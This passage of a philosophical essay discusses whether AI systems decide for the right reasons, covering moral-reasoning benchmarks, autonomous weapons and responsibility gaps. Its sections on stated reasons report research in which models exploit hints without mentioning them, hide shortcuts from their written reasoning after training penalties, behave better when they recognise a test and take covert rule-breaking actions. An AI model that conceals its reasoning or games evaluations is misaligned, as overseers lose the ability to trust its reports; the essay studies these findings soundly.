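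Passing such a test also doesn't show that the model takes the lesion to be a reason for anything. Anna, who gives Bill a birthday present only so that she can borrow money from him, would pass a test that changed the date or the weather. And if someone gave the lesion model the X-ray of a patient who died last year, it would flag him for treatment just as it would a patient in the waiting room.

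## Moral judgments by language models and the reasons they give

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can answer questions about why something matters, often as a thoughtful person might. People now ask these models for moral advice, and some models act on moral questions without human input, so it would be useful if the models' stated reasons were the ones their verdicts depended on.

In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguished producing morally appropriate outputs (moral performance) from producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (moral competence). May told the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that "you can perform well but not understand". The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)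 explains that he used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for her actual use of it.

This is close to the distinction between acting for a reason and acting in accordance with one, but competence in this sense requires only a good basis. We can therefore test a model for competence without first deciding whether the model has motives.

The main obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model might reach the right verdict by reasoning about the case or by reproducing patterns from its training data, and its answer could look the same either way. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert add in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) that the design of these models does not guarantee that the process behind a verdict resembles the moral reasoning the verdict seems to express.

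Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, designed to expose models that only imitate moral competence. Testers need new and unusual cases, because models have probably seen familiar exam questions, and commentary on them, in training. They should also put each case to the model in several wordings and formats, since researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose an option or write a short reply. Finally, testers should vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, so a competent model should judge it wrong whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday, but not when the lie is to keep a surprise party secret.

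Like the test in which a technician edits one feature of an X-ray, this test depends on somebody knowing which features ought to matter. It is easy to judge whether the day being Tuesday should matter, but much harder to judge when cultures disagree about what matters. Haas and colleagues think no clever test can remove this difficulty.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) avoids most of that disagreement by checking only whether a model's verdicts are coherent. The researchers put nine leading models in charge of three simulated situations. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it must act at once. Either choice is defensible, so the test doesn't penalize a model for making one or the other. The researchers wrote five versions of each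 situation with the same morally relevant facts, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times.

No model was coherent across all three situations. In the worst case, changing the wording alone shifted how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to nearly always. Reasonable people could disagree about these dilemmas, but they would not decide by the phrasing. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in *MORABLES*, which tests models with fables: even the best models rejected their own answers in about 20% of cases, depending on how the researchers framed the choice.

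### Picking out what matters

A typical moral test case leaves out irrelevant details and uses morally loaded words such as "steal" and "lie". Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that such cases make the task much easier for the model, because a moral agent first has to notice which facts are important.

In the first part of one study, six models and 22 members of the public responded to twelve ordinary cases from published collections. They had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why each one mattered, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

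For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues made twelve new cases from unpublished stories, removing loaded words and surrounding the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, and two of those three also did worse at weighing them. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

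The differences are moderate, though Kilov and colleagues call the reversal striking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop. Going by its scores, the assessors would prefer its list of features to the public's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The models are also old now, and the researchers had picked the best of several human answers for each case. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, whose answers the assessors rated no higher than the public's. Perhaps most adults are good at noticing what matters, or perhaps untrained assessors can't recognise a better answer.

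Still, the experiment tests something that matters in practice. A hospital's cases don't arrive with the important facts already picked out.

### Scoring the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the reasoning to consider a certain person's interests. Each criterion's author gave it a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically damaging), and another language model checked each piece of reasoning against the criteria. The team also had experts argue well for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. The two sides scored about the same, so the criteria don't seem to favour one verdict.

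Models met roughly four in five of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about logical reasoning, which concern how well a model explains its trade-offs between considerations. In one case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify the risk that students who rely on a tutor too much may soon do worse in tournaments, but the smaller GPT-5-mini did. Models' scores in mathematics and coding barely predicted their scores on these criteria.

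A model can give harmless advice without writing down a good argument for it, but it may still have had one. In several model families, the smaller models' written reasoning scored higher than the largest models'. One suggested explanation is that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Companies also often release only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the score then depends partly on the quality of the summary.

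Zhu and Lazar (2026, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*) think the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. Seth Lazar also worked on the experiments with Kilov. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written open-ended answers, so Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write lists too. On a sample of 100 cases, the lists by three leading models captured between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' criteria. Their open-ended answers had scored about 70%.

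Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. When they used language models to rewrite those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but the repaired version may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. We can't learn much about either model from a test that barely separates them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

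In Kilov's experiments, models had trouble noticing the relevant facts but reasoned from them as well as people did. On the benchmark, by contrast, models were better at identifying considerations than at weighing them against one another.

The results probably differ partly because the benchmark presents its cases as dilemmas, which makes the considerations easier to find. The standards of comparison also differ. Kilov and colleagues compared models with people, while Chiu and colleagues compared them with an expert's list of what good reasoning should include. Zhu and Lazar point out that without human scores on the same task, nobody can say whether 60% is good or bad. Models and people could be equally poor at explaining trade-offs, in which case both results would be right.

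### Stated reasons and the basis of an answer

Henselmans and colleagues tried to expose facsimiles of moral reasoning by questioning models about their arguments. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and had one of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify the kind of argument in each answer. Each kind has its own critical questions. For example, someone who argues from consequences should be able to say how likely those consequences are. The researchers put these questions to the models and had two of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the replies.

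Most models defended themselves well. Judges found a failure in 18% of the defences, and two-thirds of those came from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. Even these two mostly failed by hedging, and outright self-contradiction was rare. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strongest version of the facsimile hypothesis, that the arguments collapse under questioning, is false for these dilemmas.

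So the models can argue, but the same experiment gives a reason to doubt that they decided on the basis of those arguments. Each model whose reasoning the researchers could read justified its verdict with a different kind of argument from the one in its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since a single model did all the classifying. But MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from Lazar's laboratory, describes a similar finding by Samway and colleagues. In more than 50 models, the reasoning appealed more to duties and the explanations afterwards more to consequences.

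A good defence of a decision is weak evidence of the reason behind it. Mantel's Anna, who gives Bill a birthday present so that he will lend her money, could still write a moving paragraph about friendship. Readers are also easy to persuade. In the experiments behind *A moral Turing test*, people who did not know whether a person or a machine had written each justification favoured the machine's in particularly challenging moral scenarios.

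A better method is to add something to the prompt that shouldn't influence the answer and see whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for instance by adding an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The suggestions shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the suggestions in their step-by-step explanations.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used the method on newer models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was part of the basis for that answer, and the reasoning should have mentioned it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer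 on average, so length is not a sign that the reasoning is complete.

Young then tested twelve models whose weights anyone can download. They acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which suggests that low rates aren't inevitable. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the scoring method. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are usually all that a user reads.

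None of this means that the models are hiding something. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint might work as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, without any single step depending on it. But *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment where that explanation doesn't apply. The researchers inserted a consideration into the model's own written reasoning, such as that it should leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The insertions shaped the models' answers, but the models didn't acknowledge this.

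Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In one of Chen's experiments, a model rewarded only for outcomes learned to exploit hints to get the reward, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when training penalised a model for writing about its shortcuts, the model learned to take them without saying so. Google described a similar case in October 2026, after accidentally applying such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed fewer shortcuts, but more often took them without mentioning them.

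Some models also behave better when they treat a situation as a test, much as Kant's shopkeeper would be most honest when an inspector visited. Their good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

Most of the hint experiments used factual questions, so they don't show how often a stated *moral* reason is the real one. They do show that when a model doesn't mention a consideration, that is poor evidence that the consideration had no influence. It is more useful when the model does mention one. If a loan model's reasoning mentions the applicant's postcode, for example, the bank knows to check whether postcode influences the model's decisions.

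### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but when asked, almost all of them denied that its position had affected them. Kant thought that even the most careful self-examination can't rule out a hidden motive. So it may seem unfair to require a model to be more accurate about itself than any person is.

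I think this is a good reply to anyone who would dismiss a model's stated reasons because they are sometimes wrong, but it's a bad argument for relying on them. If a manager keeps rejecting older applicants and sincerely says they lacked experience, we still look at whom he hired. We should treat a model's explanations the same way.

Models are easier to check than loan officers in one respect, because a bank can run the same application through a model a thousand times with one detail changed, while a loan officer would soon notice the repetition. But a biased model can harm all the bank's applicants, while a biased loan officer harms only her own. Loan officers are also under some pressure to act consistently with the reasons they give, whereas a model that handles each application separately usually has no record of the reasons it gave earlier applicants.

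### Teaching the reasons behind rules

The reasons a model gives after a decision may have had nothing to do with it, so developers can try to teach the model the right reasons beforehand. Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. More traditional training rewards good answers and leaves the model to infer whatever pattern they share.

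Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude sets out the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly it explains Anthropic's reasons and relies on Claude's judgment. The argument for this approach is partly about how training generalises. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional subject, even when that won't help the person, may also learn to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs, and may do the same in conversations about other subjects.

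Dargasz's bridge robot shows the benefit of learning what a rule is for. If it had learned the purpose of its rule about people in the water, it would leave safe bathers in a swimming pool alone.

The ideal experiment would train two copies of a model to behave identically on the same cases, explain the reasons to only one of them, and then test both on cases where the rule and the reason for it support different answers. OpenAI's evidence is less direct. The company reported that deliberative alignment made its models harder to trick into giving dangerous help and also less likely to refuse harmless requests. A model that had only learned to refuse more often would also have been harder to trick, but it would have refused more harmless requests, so this is some evidence that the training taught more than caution.

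In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used the same method to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Covert actions became much rarer, even in kinds of test that the training hadn't included, but they didn't disappear. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Neither result shows that the reasons made the difference, because clearer rules or more thought before answering might have had the same effect.

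It is also unclear whose reasons these are. *Governing AI through character*, a critical study of Anthropic's public texts, argues that the company's own judgments enter early, through its choice of principles, prompts and labels. Claude can disagree openly and refuse harmful requests, but other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment. A father can't retrain a child for telling him he is being unfair, but when Claude raises the same sort of objection, Anthropic decides whether it is a good point or a fault in Claude.

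## Whether a decision is wrong because the machine lacked the right reason

Suppose a machine passed every test anyone could devise and always decided as a conscientious person would. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that there would still be a moral reason not to let it decide who lives and who dies. Their subject is autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement once someone has switched them on.

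Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can write moral judgment down as a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get moral questions wrong. The second applies even if the machine never makes a mistake. They argue that anyone who decides a matter of life and death should do so for the right reasons, and a machine can't act for reasons. They conclude that there is always some reason not to let a machine decide such matters, even when it chooses correctly.

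Philosophers still dispute whether machines can have reasons. But even if machines can't, it isn't obvious that this is a moral objection to using them.

### The soldier cases

The requirement to act for the right reasons comes from just war theory, which concerns when and how it is right to fight. On the traditional view, a state must have a just cause for going to war and must fight for the sake of that cause. Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to every soldier's decisions during the war. They think acting for good reasons is necessary for acting rightly, but not sufficient.

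Purves and colleagues support the requirement with imaginary cases. In one, Racist Soldier, a soldier fights in a just war of self-defence, but only because he hates the enemy. He kills nobody the laws of war protect. Most people would still think it wrong to send him, and Purves and colleagues argue that this is probably because he acts for the wrong reasons.

Sociopathic Soldier is more like a machine. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never treats harm to them as a reason against doing something. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers in a just war. He spares civilians and doesn't use excessive force, though not for moral reasons, and he is good at his job because killing doesn't move him. Purves and colleagues think that anyone uneasy about sending him to war should be just as uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon.

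Purves and colleagues answer the objection that every army already contains some sociopaths by distinguishing between expecting a few to slip through and having a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. They also imagine a Racist Policy, under which a state deliberately deploys racist soldiers, as the Confederacy might have done in the American Civil War. It is harder to regard a soldier's motives as his own business when the state has endorsed them.

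The soldier in Racist Soldier acts for a bad reason, while the one in Sociopathic Soldier merely lacks a good one. Racist Policy is repugnant because the state adopts its soldiers' hatred, but a state that deploys a machine adopts nobody's. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to defend the weapons. It argues that real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons but may not, whereas a machine can't act for a wrong one, so the machine is preferable to any troops we could actually send. This seems right about hatred, but a machine that hates nobody might still pick its targets by their skin colour if it had learned to do so from its training data.

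### What they concede

Purves and colleagues think there is always a strong reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but that it can be outweighed, so they don't want an absolute ban. If soldiers would kill five bystanders in a raid and a machine would kill two, saving three lives might justify sending the machine.

The objection is therefore decisive only when the machine is little or no better than the soldiers. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* holds that such a weapon need only do better than the average soldier. It cites a US Army study from the Iraq war in which troops admitted to war crimes, said they had seen others that went unreported, and said they didn't know what counted as a war crime. If those troops are typical, a good weapon might meet this standard.

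Landmines are a more awkward case. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. Imagine one that could tell soldiers from civilians and went off only under soldiers. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection applies to this mine and not to the ordinary one, since only this one chooses whom to kill, though they add that sparing civilians is a moral improvement. But anti-tank mines already go off only under a heavy weight, which spares most people on foot. It is hard to believe that adding this feature gave the mines a new moral defect.

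Driverless cars may also have to "choose" in an emergency between manoeuvres that would kill different people. Purves and colleagues reply that cars exist to carry people and would rarely face such choices, while killing is part of a weapon's ordinary use. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so the comparison should count only accidental civilian deaths, in which cars and weapons differ only slightly.

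Dombrovszki's objection fails because the requirement covers every decision to kill, including decisions to kill legitimate targets. The rarity of an autonomous car's lethal choices can't matter much either, since rarity doesn't make a decision to kill less grave. Purves and colleagues say they wouldn't be greatly troubled if their argument ruled out such cars too, and that perhaps no autonomous system could meet the standard for morally serious decisions. In that case their argument would also apply to a hospital program that chose which patient got the last intensive-care bed.

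### Whether motives affect permissibility

Many philosophers deny that a person's motive determines whether she may do something. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot in a just war who asks whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. The bombs will do the same damage whether he is aiming at the target or at the children. Thomson thought it absurd to tell him that the answer depends on his aim, so that he would have to examine his own intentions to find out whether he may go.

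In *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), a two-part paper with Jonathan Dancy, T. M. Scanlon discusses another of Thomson's examples. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will end the pain and also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and is pleased at the thought of his death. The doctor's attitude is a serious fault, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better intentions to come on duty.

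Scanlon distinguishes two uses of a moral principle. Before acting, we use it to work out what to count as a reason. Afterwards, we use it to assess how well someone did that. Confusing the two can make it look as though intentions determine what we may do. For example, a hospital may give its whole supply of a medicine to five patients instead of to one who needs all of it. It may not withhold the medicine from one patient so that he dies and his organs save five others. Scanlon thinks the cases differ because a need for organs doesn't justify an exception to the duty to treat a patient, not because the hospital intends the patient's death only in the organ case, which is the obvious explanation.

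In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning, which depends on the agent's reasons and bears on whether to blame her. This distinction accounts for an example that Purves and colleagues use to show that reasons matter. Someone might give Mary flowers to cheer her up or to make her boyfriend jealous, and only the first motive makes the gift generous. On Scanlon's view, the motive changes the gift's meaning but need not change its permissibility.

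Thomson's argument has good replies. *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (Liao 2012) argues that her examples, and similar ones from Scanlon and Frances Kamm, contain confounding factors and so don't show that intention is irrelevant. This seems plausible for the doctor, since the patient has asked for the drug. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) replies that nobody thought the pilot should work out what he may do by examining his intentions. A pilot who already intends to kill the children can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and the answer is no.

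Kamm argues that the pilot's victims have no right that he act for a good reason, since his motive makes no difference to what happens to them. McMahan answers with the case of a man whom an enemy is about to murder. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. But the man's organs could save several other people, and the murderer might damage the organs, so you shoot the man yourself. He is no worse off than if you had done nothing, yet it seems that you violated his right not to be killed. So people can have rights about how others bring about their deaths even when it makes no difference to them, and a right against intentional killing may be one of these.

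Discrimination is an even harder case for Scanlon. Suppose a landlord has one flat and two equally good applicants. He could draw lots, and the loser would have no complaint. But if he turns one of them down because she is black, he wrongs her, although she has no more claim to the flat than if he had drawn lots. It is hard to explain what he did wrong without mentioning his reason. This may be why Grover's review of *Moral Dimensions* describes Scanlon as holding only that permissibility *rarely* depends on the agent's reasons.

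However, the landlord goes wrong by having a bad reason, not by lacking a good one. Drawing lots is fine, even though it involves no reason to prefer either applicant. McMahan's defence of intention also concerns bad intentions. He notes that most people have thought a wrongful intention can make a permissible act impermissible, but few have thought a good intention can make permissible an act that would be wrong with a neutral one. If those few are mistaken, an indifferent soldier may do whatever a good soldier may do. The usual argument for the moral importance of motives therefore counts against Racist Soldier but not Sociopathic Soldier, who is the one that resembles a machine.

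William FitzPatrick's view leads to a similar result. According to a University of Oxford reading list, he holds that what matters is whether someone could do the act with an acceptable intention, not whether this agent has one. On that view, a machine may fire whenever a conscientious soldier could have.

*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (Wood, 2018) argues that Purves and colleagues confuse what makes an agent good with what makes an act good, and that a soldier's reasons matter only because they affect how he acts. Sending Sociopathic Soldier may still seem wrong because it's hard to believe that a man who doesn't care about the people the rules protect will always keep to the rules, as we are told to assume. If villagers had to choose between him and a frightened platoon that had often shot civilians, they would surely choose him.

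### From the soldier to the machine

The soldier in the Sociopathic Soldier case is a person, and we expect people to care when they kill someone. If a weapon isn't an agent, its not caring is no more a failure than a bullet's. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that such weapons can malfunction or make mistakes but can't commit war crimes, and that they inherit their goals from us. It quotes George Lucas, who held that morality and legality belong to the whole system, not only to its mechanical parts.

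Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, suggests that on Robillard's view the weapon is less an independent agent than a social construction, made up of the people who build and use it. If so, a strike may still be made for good reasons, which come from those people. For example, a commander may send a weapon to stop an invasion and choose a stretch of sea where there are only enemy warships.

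Two of the three original critics, Jenkins and Purves, later moved partway in this direction. In a 2017 essay with Brian Talbot, they argued that moral constraints on agents, such as the rule against killing one person to save two, don't apply to what robots do. They concluded that robots should aim at the best results, even if that would be the wrong aim for a person, but that it is sometimes wrong for people to build such robots.

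A defender of the 2015 argument could say that the requirement applies to whoever hands over the decision. A judge who convicts by tossing a coin wrongs even guilty defendants, though the coin does nothing wrong. This is a fair reply, but the trouble with the coin is that its result doesn't depend on whether the defendant is guilty. If the judge relied on a good fingerprint test instead, nobody would object that the test has no concern for justice. Defendants can demand that the verdict depend on whether they are guilty.

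Dombrovszki thinks it may be enough for commanders to have the right intention, because the chain of command makes them responsible for what their soldiers do. But a commander's reasons are general. When the weapon classifies a particular man as a soldier because he is carrying something long and thin, nobody has judged that he is one. The same is true when an officer orders the shelling of a position without knowing who is there, so the difference between autonomous weapons and older ones is a matter of degree. That difference still gives the commander a duty to find out which features the weapon uses to identify soldiers before deploying it where civilians carry similar objects, such as fishing rods.

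### Whether conformity is the better aim

The objection would not apply to a machine that could act for moral reasons, and some researchers have wanted to build one. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, quotes a proposal from 2000 that the ultimate aim should be "to build a morally praiseworthy agent", and argues that most people who want moral machines wouldn't want such an agent.

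A praiseworthy machine would have to follow moral rules because it valued them, not because it feared punishment or was hardwired to obey. It would therefore need to be able to examine its own beliefs and desires and decide whether they were good reasons for acting. But a machine that can do this could also reject a moral rule, perhaps because it noticed that our rules are incomplete or contradict one another. Podschwadek concludes that such a machine wouldn't reliably conform to moral standards.

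Being able to do wrong doesn't make someone likely to do it. An honest cashier could steal from the till every day and never does. Still, the risk is worse for machines, because a cashier who starts stealing is one person, while a weapon that stopped following the laws of war might have thousands of identical copies.

Making machines that can't reject their rules also has a drawback, because a tyrant could use them as an army in which nobody refuses orders. Sociopathic Soldier behaves well because his orders are lawful, and he would presumably follow criminal ones just as eagerly. Human armies have some protection against criminal orders because some soldiers refuse to carry them out. Armies still need such people when they fight at a distance, and Rebera and Wood (2025) think the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that a soldier's virtues still matter.

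Madock raises a different difficulty. A machine capable of moral reasoning at a human level would deserve the same moral consideration as a person. Sending it to be destroyed would be no better than sending a soldier, so there would be no point in having it. This argument assumes that moral reasoning is enough to deserve that consideration, which someone who thinks only feeling matters would deny. But if Madock is right, a weapon that met the objection by reasoning morally would lose much of its use.

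Machines can learn from criticism without having convictions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots are certain to make mistakes, so they need to respond appropriately when people blame them. Dargasz's bridge robot did something like this after it rolled past a swimmer. It felt no guilt, but it learned a rule about rescue from its judge.

For now, conformity seems the better aim for weapons. People can test whether a weapon conforms to the laws of war and withdraw it if it doesn't, but nobody yet has a good test of whether a machine's convictions are sound. With that aim, the people who launch the weapon must be the ones able to refuse a criminal order, so an army that replaces most of its soldiers with machines needs other ways to stop commanders who give such orders.

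### What the person affected can complain about

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills an enemy soldier whom a human soldier would have been entitled to kill. Someone who objects might mean that the killing was wrong, that the weapon deserves no credit for choosing the right target, or that the dead man suffered a kind of disrespect.

The argument gives little support to the claim that the killing was wrong, since neither the discrimination case nor McMahan's defence of intention shows that lacking a good motive makes an otherwise permissible act wrong. Madock offers a quicker refutation, which fails. He imagines a war in which machines fight only other machines, in a zone without people. He says this is surely permissible, yet Purves and colleagues would have to forbid it because the machines don't act for the right reasons. But their requirement applies to matters of life and death, and no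 lives are at stake in Madock's war. They also allow that the objection can be outweighed, and sparing every soldier would be an excellent reason to override it.

If machines can't act for reasons, they deserve no credit. Purves and colleagues say they could use Markovits's account of moral worth to restate their objection as the claim that autonomous weapons can't perform morally worthy actions. But right acts without moral worth are very common. Kant's shopkeeper performs one whenever she gives a child the correct change. Purves and colleagues also note that if a robot fought admirably there might be nobody to praise, but they find this "merit gap" much less worrying than having nobody to blame.

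The complaint about disrespect is more promising, because someone can disrespect you while doing something they are otherwise entitled to do. Sparrow argues in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of our enemies. He follows Thomas Nagel in holding that we must treat the enemy as a person even in war, and adds that what counts as respect depends partly on shared social understandings. He takes the public's revulsion at these weapons as evidence that people think them incompatible with respect. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins base the complaint on a martial contract, an understanding between opposing soldiers about who may kill them. Soldiers accept that other human beings may target them, but not that machines may, so a commander who sends an autonomous weapon breaks the contract.

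It isn't clear that soldiers have ever agreed to anything so specific. Mines and long-range missiles have killed many soldiers whom their users never saw, and few people think this breached an agreement. Sparrow's version also depends on attitudes that could change as people get used to the weapons. He acknowledges that the strongest form of his argument requires us to regard the robot itself as doing the killing. If the robot is only an instrument, any disrespect must come from the people who sent it.

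Scanlon held that an act's meaning depends on the reasons of whoever performs it. The people who put a machine to work have reasons even if the machine has none, so the meaning of using it can depend on theirs. Suppose one bank adopts a loan model after checking that it refuses people only when they probably can't repay, and another adopts the same model because it is cheap, without checking. Both may correctly refuse the same woman, but only the second bank has treated her as though it didn't matter whether the refusal was correct.

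## What those who deploy a system must know and be able to answer for

Even a bank that checked its loan model carefully before adopting it will sometimes refuse an applicant who would have repaid. Nobody at the bank chose to refuse that applicant in particular. The developers may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask, and blaming the model seems pointless. Cases like this have led philosophers to worry about responsibility gaps.

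### How a gap opens

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. The maker tells the operator how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows the instructions takes on responsibility for the results. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In each case, whoever had control is responsible, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.

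Machines that keep learning after deployment don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to pick its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer chose a sensible method and implemented it correctly. The rover went wrong because of what it had learned on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, so an error needn't mean somebody was careless. Matthias doesn't think we can realistically stop using such machines.

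A company that sells self-adjusting lifts still knows that they will occasionally strand somebody, even if it can't predict whom, and Matthias accepts that the company may be responsible for selling them without a warning. Some responsibility gaps also aren't a problem. If a technician on Earth loses a rover while steering it through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, we don't look for a culprit, and society bears the cost.

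Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It hasn't malfunctioned, and perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody to hold responsible for the weapon's decision. The programmers built it to make its own decisions, the commanding officer couldn't predict this one, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine itself responsible. Sparrow thinks a dead soldier's family is entitled to know who is responsible for his death and what their reasons were, and he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

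Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A general who did so could tell a victim's family who was responsible. But she couldn't give them reasons for the death, because when she accepted responsibility she didn't know whom the weapon would kill or on what grounds.

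Another remedy is to have a person approve each decision. Sparrow thinks this would work in war only until the pace of battle made the person a handicap. There is usually more time in hiring.

### Herbert and April

Baum and colleagues ask what the person who approves the decisions would need to know. In their hiring example, Herbert makes the final decision but can't see how the program that advises him works. They want him to be responsible partly because a manager who expects blame for bad decisions will take more care. They also appeal to justice. If the program marks April down because she is a Black woman, she has been harmed by a process that people set up. She should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong and make amends, whereas Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster, has nobody to be angry with.

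The developers may not be the right people to blame. They often have no data on characteristics such as applicants' sexual orientation, so they can't easily test for bias. A program may also be unfair only to people with an unusual combination of characteristics. *That wasn't me!*, a short Lamarr Institute piece by Eva Schmidt, who also worked on the Herbert case, adds that the company may have relied on a trusted organisation's certificate that the program was free of bias.

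Putting Herbert in charge closes the gap only if he can know what he is doing. He knows that he is rejecting April, but if he has good grounds to trust the program, he can't know that he is discriminating against her, just as the person at the light switch couldn't know that she was burning a neighbour. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't responsible for the discrimination. If the program reported that it had marked April down for her college, her hobbies and her postcode, he might notice that the college was historically Black and wonder whether the program was discriminating.

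Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert and the program disagree. Herbert has put April among his top three because of her work experience, grades, languages and time abroad, which are good but not conclusive reasons. The program ranks her somewhere in the top ten. It may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think whatever he does will be arbitrary. Even if he secretly wanted to damage the company by hiring badly, he wouldn't know which choice would do it.

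Anyone who gives a manager a program's advice without explaining it faces a dilemma. If the advice agrees with the manager, it changes nothing, because he would have done the same anyway. If it disagrees and his own reasons aren't conclusive, he can't responsibly decide without knowing the program's grounds.

Herbert can partly escape this dilemma. Suppose he and the program each judge whether 400 applicants are suitable. Herbert is right about 300 and the program about 340, and their errors are independent. They will agree about 270 applicants and be right about 255 of those, or 94%. Herbert alone is right only 75% of the time, so agreement gives him good reason to be more confident, and he can spend his time on the other 130. He can also gather more evidence before choosing between his own judgment and the program's, for example by ringing April's referees or interviewing her again. Baum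 and colleagues are right about cases where he has to decide on the evidence he already has, which may be most cases in a busy personnel department.

### Is a good record enough?

Herbert and the program disagree about 130 applicants. The program is right about 85 of them and Herbert about 45. If he sides with the program every time, his choice isn't arbitrary, because the program is right almost twice as often as he is. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a known track record eases the problem. They add that a person and a program may have equally good records, and that records are hard to establish in hiring because a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

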